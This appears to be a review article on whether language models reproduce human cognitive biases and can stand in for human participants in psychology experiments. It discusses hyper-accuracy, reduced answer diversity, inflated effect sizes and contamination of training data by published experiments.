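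GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing a favorable essay about him and lower after writing a critical one. The gap between the two sets of ratings was 3.2 standard deviations when the researchers assigned the essay and 4.2 when they let the model choose which to write. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues say effects this large don't occur in research on people, and they interpret the role of choice as an analog of a human sense of self.

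The model may not have shown a stronger version of the human effect. On the study's common scale, the gap in ratings after ordered essays was about three-quarters of the gap after chosen ones, whereas people who act under orders usually change little. Ratings from repeated runs of one model also probably vary less than ratings from a group of people, so the same movement on a seven-point scale would equal more standard deviations. A larger effect in standard deviations therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o's ratings moved further than people's would.

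Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first of the two studies, but had the model write the essay in some conversations and the user supply it in others. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Since dissonance depends on having written the essay oneself, Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model was only responding to the text in the conversation.

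Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiment doesn't explain the effect of choice. For that, they argue that small changes of wording often have odd effects on language models. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the criticism. Whichever side is right, these experiments tested a single model, so they can't show a trend.

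### Does bias grow from one generation to the next?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that bias in AI "intensifies across model generations". Their paper is a commentary and reports no new experiments. Where they make the claim in detail, they say more cautiously that many biases "appear to be increasing", and they cite five studies.

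The five studies that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite for growth in bias across model generations all concern judgments about people and social groups, including judgments from dialect and from faces. They therefore don't cover reasoning errors, which became rarer in the newer models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the dissonance experiments and Cheung and colleagues' paper for a different claim, that models often show human biases in exaggerated form.

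In the dialect study, models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when given the same content in African American English instead of Standard American English, they were more likely to assign the speaker a low-status job or a death sentence. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that this happens because preference training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but doesn't remove the hidden association, which grows as models get larger. If so, newer models would resemble people who sincerely reject a prejudice that still affects their decisions. To trace where each bias comes from, the researchers ask developers to keep old models available and to give auditors copies saved at successive stages of training.

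### More biased is not always more humanlike

When a model exaggerates a human bias, it is unclear whether to call the model more or less humanlike. In Hou and colleagues' Stroop task, for example, conflict lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in people and 37 in the models. A model with no Stroop effect would have been closer to people, with a difference of 5 points instead of 32.

Reporting direction and size separately would be clearer. Direction is whether the model's answers shift the same way as people's. Size could be the ratio of the model's shift to the human shift, both measured on the original scale. A ratio of 1 means the shifts are the same size, a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates the bias, and a negative ratio means the model's bias is in the opposite direction. The ratio is about 7 for the Stroop task. Where people show almost no bias, as with the preference for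 "no" in moral dilemmas, the ratio is meaningless and researchers should report only the model's shift.

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Like people, the models broadly favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

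The way Bini and colleagues sort answers can hide the same kind of exaggeration. Three models made the typical human pair of choices about the $500 in every run, but people only tend to choose that way.

Some biases have no clear connection to people. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. They tested no people, so their study can't establish whether this bias is humanlike.

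### Why beliefs and preferences might change differently

In Bini and colleagues' results, errors of logic and probability became rarer, while human biases persisted in choices about risk. One possible explanation is that belief questions have answers that someone can check. A textbook, a rater or a program can confirm which cards to turn over in Wason's task, so training can reward the correct choice. There is no such check for whether a person should prefer a sure $500 to a gamble, or how to rate a politician. On these questions, a model may keep the tendencies it learned from human text or learn whatever raters approve of, and raters share many common human preferences.

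Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Forecasts five steps ahead have a best answer, yet the larger models still made the human error. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed no omission bias, so that bias can't simply be left over from human text. Some preference questions are also partly checkable, since a program could verify that a model chooses the same way in both of Kahneman and Tversky's scenarios, and a developer could reward it for doing so.

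Testing reasoning models on questions about both beliefs and preferences would help show whether bias depends on having answers that can be checked. If it does, outcome-based reinforcement learning should reduce errors about beliefs and leave preferences mostly unchanged. But a habit of calculating might carry over from belief questions to preference questions. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, when a model labeled its reasoning on a preference question as analytical instead of intuitive, its answer was about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. A reasoning model that treats every choice as a calculation could lose human attitudes to risk even if nobody trained it to.

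## Simulated participants that are too accurate and too alike

Psychology experiments usually compare groups of people who differ even within each group, so a language model that replaces the participants has to produce a whole sample of answers. The simulated people may know or work out more than real people do, and they may agree with one another more than real people would. The average effect may also be too large or too small. Larger models have generally reproduced average effects better, but their simulated people have often been too accurate and too similar.

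### Many participants from one model

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce four well-known studies. They call this a Turing Experiment, in which a machine has to produce the results of a whole study rather than pass for one person, as in Turing's test.

To simulate a participant, Aher and colleagues used a program to write the beginning of a record about a named person, which the model then completed. They made 1,000 participants by pairing both "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in US census data. In a grammar experiment, the record might end just before the word "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The program rescales the model's probabilities for the two words to add up to one. If they are 0.57 and 0.38, the participant calls the sentence grammatical with probability 0.60. The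 sum before rescaling, here 0.95, is the validity rate. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until this rate was close to 1, and only then looked at the results, so they couldn't pick the wording that gave the expected finding.

They ran the first three experiments on five OpenAI models, which from cheapest to most expensive were ada, babbage, curie, davinci-001 and davinci-002.

- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, although accepting would earn them more. With davinci-002, simulated responders nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. In the other four models, the size of the offer made little or no difference.
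- **Garden-path sentences.** "While Anna dressed the baby spat on the bed" is grammatical, but readers tend to assume at first that Anna is dressing the baby. Davinci-002's participants called such sentences ungrammatical more often than versions with a clarifying comma. The comparison with people is loose, because the human study measured misunderstanding, not judgments of grammar.
- **Milgram's obedience study.** An experimenter orders the participant to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks, which are fake. At each of 30 levels, davinci-002 wrote what the participant did, and further prompts classified this as obeying, disobeying or leaving. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Samples of this size could easily differ that much by chance.

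The names also affected the results. In the ultimatum game, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Studies of people have found gender differences too, but not consistently, so the model may have exaggerated a stereotype.

### Everyone knows the melting point of aluminum

In the fourth experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten factual questions. They wrote in the prompt that participants could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. They added the title "Mx.", which brought the number of participants to 1,500, and included newer models and the base version of davinci. For five of the questions, they had answers from an earlier study of 52 people. The table shows the median answer to three of those five, followed in brackets by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th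 and 75th percentiles).

| | Melting point of aluminum (correct: 660 °C) | Bones in an adult (correct: 206) | Days in a year on Mars (correct: 687) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 240 (532) | 190 (108) | 365 (376) |
| Ada | 163 (107) | 10 (21) | 10 (3) |
| Babbage | 133 (135) | 18 (16) | 6 (108) |
| Curie | 6 (80) | 6 (1) | 6 (5) |
| Davinci, base model | 435 (887) | 136 (346) | 327 (658) |
| Davinci-001 | 660 (0) | 206 (0) | 365 (254) |
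| Davinci-002 | 660 (0) | 206 (180) | 366 (322) |
| Davinci-003 | 660 (0) | 206 (0) | 687 (0) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 660 (0) | 206 (0) | 687 (0) |
| GPT-4 | 660 (0) | 206 (0) | 687 (0) |

A range of 0 means that at least half of the simulated participants gave exactly the same answer. With davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5, most of them were exactly right on all ten questions, including how many chromosomes a dog has. Simulated participants answer factual questions far more accurately than real participants do, which Aher and colleagues call the hyper-accuracy distortion.

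GPT-4 also made a fictional child too accurate. When Aher and colleagues asked it for a story about a five-year-old guessing how long a trip to the moon would take, it had the girl divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour to get about 3,982 hours.

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training for truthfulness caused the distortion. The base version of davinci gave answers that were often wrong and varied widely, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI had not published how the later versions differed, so other changes could be responsible. The base model did not match people well either, because its answers varied more than theirs on all three questions in the table.

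### The same answer a thousand times

Simulated participants can also be too alike on questions with no correct answer. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) ran 14 studies on davinci-003, about 1,000 times each. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies with large samples.

In six of the 14 studies, Park and colleagues could not do their planned analysis because nearly every run (their threshold was 99%) gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded as if the question had a correct answer.

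| | People in Many Labs 2 | Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% |
| May push a man in front of a trolley to save five | 17% | 0% |
| Would travel for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% |
| Would travel for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% |

The last two rows show how a loss of spread can hide an average effect. People are more willing to travel when the saving is on the cheap item, even though the amount saved is the same. The model chose to travel in every run of both conditions, so the effect could not appear.

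In another study, the uniformity of the model's answers made an effect much larger than it was in people. People judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. Cohen's d, a common measure of such differences, divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation of the answers within them. It was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for davinci-003.

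When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, three of the nine near-unanimous answers they checked changed substantially. On political orientation, the model almost always picked the last option, which was strongly conservative in the original order (99.6% of runs) and strongly liberal in the reversed order (99.3%).

### Replicated effects that are too large

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), a larger study, shows that models can often reproduce the direction of an effect. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals in which participants read and responded to a scenario. Each model answered as many times as the original study had participants. They counted an effect as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

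| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Interaction effects replicated | 46% | 62% | 63% |
| Average effect size (people: 0.27) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Original null results that became significant | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Change in the difference between conditions | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| Change in the standard deviation | −45% | −52% | −44% |

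In an interaction effect, the influence of one factor depends on another. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) also found these effects harder to reproduce, with simulated participants replicating 76% of main effects from media research but only 27% of interactions. The effect sizes in the table are Fisher's z, a transformed correlation.

The last two rows help explain the inflated effects. Suppose two human groups differ by half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5. Reducing the standard deviation by 45% would alone raise d to about 0.9, and increasing the difference by 147% would alone raise it to about 1.2. The effects are therefore inflated both because the models' answers varied too little and because the scenarios changed the models' answers more than they changed people's.

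Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the null results that became significant in the simulations. Models don't get tired or distracted, so they might reveal real effects that noise hides in human data. The results could also be false positives. Without new human data, the second explanation seems safer, because a significance test treats the answers as coming from different people, while repeated runs all come from one model. With enough runs, even a slight reaction to the wording becomes significant.

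GPT-4 also replicated a smaller share of main effects in studies involving race (42%) than in other studies (77%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference, so the gap may depend on how each developer trains its models to handle sensitive subjects.

### Digital twins in 2026

Newer models given much more detailed descriptions of people still show the same problems. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models personal profiles from a dataset of 2,058 Americans and had them complete 17 tasks as those people. These digital twins were 68% to 72% accurate on average. But on individual questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline. A twin can often be right by giving the typical answer, without capturing how its person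 differs from others.

One task tested probability matching, the tendency to predict an outcome about as often as it occurs. If an outcome occurs 70% of the time, many people predict it about 70% of the time and are right only 58% of the time. Predicting it every time would make them right 70% of the time. In the study, 30% of people chose this better strategy, while all of the models did.

In another task, participants saw an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa. People's estimates usually shift toward such a number. The models mostly gave the correct answer, 54, regardless of the arbitrary number. The rate was 93% for gpt-oss-120b, 99.3% for Gemma 4 and 99.95% for Qwen 2.5 Max. This is the hyper-accuracy distortion again, even though each model had a profile of the person it was meant to imitate.

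A third task tested omission bias with a decision about a vaccine. Five of the models refused the vaccine in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases, while roughly 45% of people refused it. Training to give sound health advice could explain the models' low refusal rate, so the result does not necessarily mean that they lack omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found an exaggerated form of the bias in other dilemmas.

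The models kept some human biases. Of 16 effects present in the human sample, Gemma 4 reproduced 5 and most other models reproduced 6 or 7. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, compared with 7 for two older DeepSeek models. Zhang and Ma suggest that post-training may reward normatively correct answers, but their results can't confirm this because they didn't compare base models with post-trained ones.

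### Fidelity and model size

Larger models seem to reproduce average effects more easily. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters replicated three of the nine, while the 72-billion version replicated seven.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on whole distributions of answers. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. It uses the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The score compares this with the distance for a program that gives every option the same probability:

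score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ equal-probability program's distance)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the program scores 0. In the invented bat-and-ball example, people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three answers, so the program's distance is 26.7 points. Model Y's distance is 20 points, so it scores 25. Model X, which is nearly always correct, has a distance of 68 points and scores −155. The example divides by the program's distance on a single question, but SimBench divides by the program's average distance over each dataset to keep scores stable.

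The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Scores rose with size in each model family that Hu and colleagues could compare. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. The gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of size, so each further point requires a larger increase in parameters than the last.

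More reasoning did not bring similar gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell slightly to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering, and o4-mini rose only from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for people's quick judgments, but they tested few models and none from 2026.

Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on those where opinions are widely divided. This may partly reflect a difference in method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each option but asked the tuned models to write down what percentage of people would choose it.

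### What the remedies restore

The most obvious remedy, describing each participant in more detail, has had limited success. Giving participants different names varied their answers in the ultimatum game, but most of the 1,500 participants still gave the correct melting point of aluminum. Park and colleagues gave davinci-003 random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and in all 982 runs the model still answered that pushing the man was wrong. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that naming a demographic group lowered the scores of five leading models by 1 to 5 points. The drop was largest, about 10 points, for groups defined by religious practice. They had chosen questions on which groups differ strongly, so these drops are probably close to a worst case.

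Models predict some traits better when given more relevant information about a person. When Zhang and Ma's models predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, a person's earlier answers on closely related subjects worked nearly as well as the full profile, and far better than demographics alone. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found that people's social media posts did not consistently improve predictions, which often stayed near the middle for people with extreme scores. Binz and colleagues also found that persona prompts failed to predict individuals in Psych-201. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores, its answers were fairly consistent with them, so inferring the traits may be harder for it than acting them out.

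Another remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely answers more common. A temperature of T raises the ratio between the probabilities of two possible next tokens to the power 1/T. A model that gives one answer 99.9% of the time at the usual temperature of 1 still gives it about 97% of the time at 2. Matching the 83% of people who object to pushing the man would take a temperature of about 4.4.

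A higher temperature also moves every question toward an even split, whether or not people are evenly divided, but it never changes which answer is most likely. Only 32% of people would travel for the discount on the expensive item, but if travelling is a model's more likely answer, no temperature can bring its share below 50%. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), higher temperatures produced fewer usable answers, while lower ones left almost no variation and inflated the effects. Temperature can therefore restore some variation, but not human accuracy or the differences between particular people.

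Asking a model to predict the distribution of answers works better. Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did substantially better when they stated percentages than when the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. This method recovers some of the variation within a group, in line with the *BehaviorBench* results. But it doesn't produce individual participants, whom a researcher would need for a study like Milgram's, where each step depends on the last.

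*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to deal with inflated effects by using models only to rank interventions, then testing the most promising ones on people. Cui and colleagues' results give this some support, but the ranking would still be rough, since the effect sizes for GPT-4 and for people had a rank correlation of 0.51.

Researchers can also correct a model's answers with data from real people. Zhang and Ma used part of their human sample to estimate how far the twins' answers were off on each question. This largely removed the errors in average trait scores, but barely improved the correlation between each person and their twin on individual questions. They also adjusted the twins' answers to match the overall distribution of human answers. This lowered the correlations, because the added variation did not correspond to real differences between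 people.

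## Whether models have already read the experiments

Simulated participants can often state facts that real participants don't know, such as the melting point of aluminum. A model's training data may also include material about the experiment itself, which is called contamination. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, has been in print for two decades, along with the answers people usually give and why they are wrong.

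Three kinds of training text can contaminate a psychology test: the exact wording of an item, the reported result (for example, that most people answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem), and commentary that explains the trap and gives the right answer. All three often appear in the same paragraph. Developers try to remove known test questions from training data, but the usual filters match identical runs of words and miss puzzles retold in different words. Developers also have little reason to remove a textbook chapter on human bias.

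### Two opposite effects

A model looks more humanlike if it repeats participants' answers from its training data, and less humanlike if it repeats the correct solution. GPT-3 may have done both in Binz and Schulz's tests. It gave the usual human answer to the Linda problem, but it gave the textbook solution to Wason's card task until they reordered the cards.

Contamination could produce both the rise and the fall of humanlike errors without any change in how models reason. An intermediate model may have learned only that "10 cents" tends to follow questions like the bat-and-ball problem. A later model, trained more and pushed harder toward correct answers, may recall the explanation instead. Hagendorff and colleagues and Yax and colleagues rewrote the problems, so models probably did not recall exact answers, but they could still have learned the method for solving that type of problem.

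### Asking models to name the study

The simplest check is to show a model the experimental materials and ask where they come from. Wu and colleagues did this for *COGGYM*, using models without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title of the source paper in 29 of 175 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. The team also checked whether each model matched people better on studies whose titles it came closer to recalling. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12 and none was statistically significant, though a small benefit from recall remains possible. Asking for titles can also miss some of what a model has read, since it could know a finding from a textbook without having learned the paper's title.

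In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) set an easier test, asking models to name either the authors or the type of experiment. One of their two studies found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The other used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. The agreement score in the table is the estimated probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

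| | Side-effect study: recognized | Side-effect study: agreement | Trust game: recognized | Trust game: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Gpt-oss-120b reproduced the side-effect result almost perfectly while rarely recognizing the study. Both models usually recognized the trust game but failed to reproduce its result. Recognizing a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. But a model may have learned a result without being able to identify its source, so a low recognition rate doesn't show that the study was missing from the model's training data.

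Researchers can also remove part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this kind of probe on knowledge tests. The method works even on commercial models whose training data outsiders can't search. A model that supplies the exact missing words has very probably seen the question, though a model that can't supply them may still remember the gist.

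### Telling the model which experiment it is in

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the group's answer about a third of the time. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated this and other experiments on language models, varying the instructions and the content. The instructions either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the famous version or an invented one with the same structure, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines.

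The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b when Bose gave it no personality to act out. Framing is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a sure option described as a gain than one described as a loss. Sunk cost, in the same units, is how much more often the model continued a failing project after being told of past spending. For anchoring, 0 means an arbitrary number had no effect on the model's estimate and 1 means the estimate essentially repeated it.

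| | People | Unnamed, famous | Unnamed, invented | Named, famous | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 2 | 62 | 79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gpt-oss-120b never followed the group unless the instructions named the experiment. When it did follow the group, it gave the correct answer in its explanation and then switched to the group's answer. It may have been reproducing a result from its training data, or the word "conformity" may have prompted it to conform. Bose did not try a misleading name, which could have separated these explanations. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name.

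When asked to act as someone who values group harmony, however, the larger Llama model conformed on 46% of trials in the named, famous version and 4% in the named, invented version. We would expect this drop if the model was recalling Asch's experiment in particular, but the symbol task was also harder for the Llama models, which complicates the comparison.

The framing effect also depended on the name, but it was larger with the invented scenario than with the famous one, so gpt-oss-120b can't simply have been repeating the published percentages. It may still have learned more generally what framing experiments are supposed to show. The comparison uses only one scenario of each kind, so the increase could be specific to that pair.

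Anchoring depended on whether the model already knew the answer. This helps explain why nearly all of Zhang and Ma's digital twins gave the correct number of African countries whatever number they saw first. A model that knows the fact can resist anchoring on such a question without having read about anchoring. When the quantity is invented, the arbitrary number is the only information the model has, so using it may be reasonable. People fall between these extremes, since they are drawn toward the number even when they have some idea of the answer.

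### Altered stories

If a model only remembers a famous item, changing the details should make it fail. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, about as well as nine-year-old children. In one test, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in such stories, for example by making the bag transparent so that she can see the popcorn and has no false belief. Models that had passed the original tests failed on the altered ones.

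This looks like recall of the standard story, but it could also come from a lack of common sense. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find the cause of the errors. They concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model could fail to infer this whether or not it had memorized the original story.

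The doubt also applies to later successes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes tests in which GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony. It adds that GPT-4's training data probably included those tests, and that large models don't always solve reworded versions of a more complex false-belief story.

Other attempts at rewording have had very different effects. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased their two studies or replaced the names in them, average agreement scores across four models fell by at most 0.052. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), the model Aya-23 approved of diverting a runaway trolley in 2.8% of runs with the classic wording and in 100% with an equivalent story set in the sky. GPT-4o mini approved almost every time in both versions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewording knowledge tests lowered accuracy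 by about 20 points in law and ethics but only 5 in mathematics and 2 in history. History and mathematics were also among the least contaminated subjects in their categories.

Models can react to details of wording that have nothing to do with memory, so a change of answer after rewording does not prove contamination. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that listing two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 points. A stable answer does not rule out contamination either, because a model may recognize the structure of a famous problem in any wording.

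A more informative test changes a few words in an item so that its meaning changes a lot, then compares the model's new answers with people's. Because the altered item is new, no one has published how people respond to it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found notable differences between human and model answers to such items. Even Centaur, which was trained on many people's responses, showed these differences.

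### Making the famous answer wrong

Recall is easier to detect when the remembered answer differs from the correct one. In Avena and colleagues' Monty Hall problem with two sheep, for example, switching is wrong, although it is right in the famous version.

Bin Tareaf applied the same idea to economic games. In the altered ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points and a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 instead of nothing. To earn the most, the responder should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A model that repeats typical human behavior would start accepting at a lower offer. Bin Tareaf gave twelve open-weight models the same fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

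The only model trained for reasoning was also the only one to put its boundary where the payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Another developed a boundary only when the payoffs changed and put it at the level typical of people, which looks most like recall of the human result. The remaining three never had a clear boundary, so they were following neither the payoffs nor the published result.

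Another of Bin Tareaf's games counts against simple recall. When people repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a shared pool, they usually start near half of what they have and contribute less over time. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched people's contributions at the end. Both the starting level and the decline are well known in the literature, so a model that recalled it should have been able to reproduce both.

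All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the reasoning model completed only part of the test series. We can therefore infer little from the results about the largest current models, and one reasoning model isn't enough to show that reasoning training caused the success.

### Can researchers tell emergence from data leakage?

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported that groups of language models can form social conventions. In their naming game, the software repeatedly paired models at random and rewarded both if they chose the same name. The group eventually settled on one name, although no model could see the whole group. The researchers described this as spontaneous emergence.

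In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have learned the expected outcome from their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models classified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. They were less reliable at predicting that the group would converge. Models that reproduce training text about such games could behave just like models that form a convention for themselves, so researchers can't tell which has happened by observing a convention.

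The abstract of Barrie and Törnberg's paper goes further, calling leakage the better explanation. Their test supports only the weaker claim, because it shows that the models had relevant knowledge but not that they used it while playing.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make three main points.

- Knowing the game doesn't tell a model which name to choose, because all the names earn the same reward.
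- The models took the instructions to describe a game between two players. Repeating a successful name forever is sensible with one partner, but in a large group it would leave different pairs stuck on different names.
- A small number of models that always chose another name could overturn an established convention. Models following a memorized script should have kept the winning name.

They concede that the ultimatum game may be harder to defend. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses described their choices in the game as based on existing research.

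Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game suggests a different explanation. At first, all the models in a group received the ten names in the same order and tended to favor the same one, so they needed little negotiation to agree. When each model received the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still reliably reached agreement in their groups, but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. The quick agreement had depended on a shared preference, which is different from both knowledge of the experiment and negotiation. Barrie and Törnberg are right that the outcome alone can't separate these explanations, but changing one part of the experiment at a time can separate some of them.

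*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which players can cooperate or betray each other in every round. The models knew a lot of the published research, but they played in clearly different styles and adapted to opponents they could not have encountered in it. This makes it unlikely that they were all following one memorized strategy. The differences in style are weaker evidence than the adaptation, since each developer's training could have favored different strategies from the same literature.

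### Results that no one had published

The most direct way to prevent recall is to test a model on results that were not public when its training data ended. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in each condition and predicted each effect from the differences between conditions. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

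GPT-4's accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so recall of particular results can't account for most of its success. Its training data probably included many similar experiments, though, and it could have learned from them which kinds of message tend to persuade Americans. It also overestimated the size of the effects, as the models in Cui and colleagues' replications did.

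Predicting the outcome of a survey experiment is also different from making people's mistakes on a reasoning puzzle. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a model can predict average human responses without having seen them, but we can't infer from this whether GPT-4's correct answers to bat-and-ball problems came from memory.

Studies described as "unseen" may still have been in a model's pretraining data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from past experiments. Their best model's predictions became 36% more aligned with human responses in "completely unseen studies". Those studies were not used in the finetuning, but they came from a collection of openly available experiments, so pretraining may have included some of them.

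### What contamination cannot easily explain

A base model and its post-trained version learned from the same pretraining text, so contamination in that text can't fully explain differences between their answers. In Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, for example, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed omission bias and the base model didn't.

The comparison has limits, because post-training data can contain the puzzles too. A developer collecting reasoning problems with clear answers could easily include the bat-and-ball problem, or hundreds of variants. Even without the exact items, a model can be trained on the same type of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this kind of training from leaking test data and doesn't treat it as misconduct, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models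 and claims that new abilities have emerged.

Post-training could also change which memorized answer a model gives, without adding any new ones. Suppose a base model has read both that most people answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem and that the correct answer is 5 cents. It may give the common answer when continuing a questionnaire, then give the correct one after being trained as a helpful assistant. Comparing the two versions would show that post-training changed the answer, but not that it made the model better at reasoning.

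Matches with individual responses are also hard to explain by recall, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Papers usually report averages, not what one participant chose on the fortieth trial after a particular run of wins and losses. Some researchers publish their raw data, but a model would have to remember long tables of numbers and connect them to a session presented in a different form. Collections such as Psych-201 have the advantage of recording whole sessions, so researchers can test models on individual responses. A model that predicts these responses well has more likely learned general patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded.

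### Is reading about people a flaw?

Pretraining teaches a model about people from text, so it would be odd to count everything it learns that way as contamination. People learn from research too. Barrie and Törnberg point to evidence that economics students are more likely than others to play coordination games as the theory predicts. People who have read Frederick's paper will also answer 5 cents to its bat-and-ball problem, which doesn't make them less human.

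Whether this knowledge is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to find out. If the goal is to forecast how the public will react to a new policy, what the model has learned from earlier studies can help, and its ability to predict unpublished results matters more than where that ability came from. Memory of a particular published result is less useful, because it doesn't help with a policy that no one has tested.

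A researcher who wants to know how a model will behave in ordinary use has more reason to worry that it has already read the experiments. Someone who tested gpt-oss-120b only with Asch's experiment named in the instructions would conclude that it gives in to groups far more than people do. But it never gave in when the instructions didn't name the experiment, which is closer to how it would encounter a group of mistaken colleagues at work.

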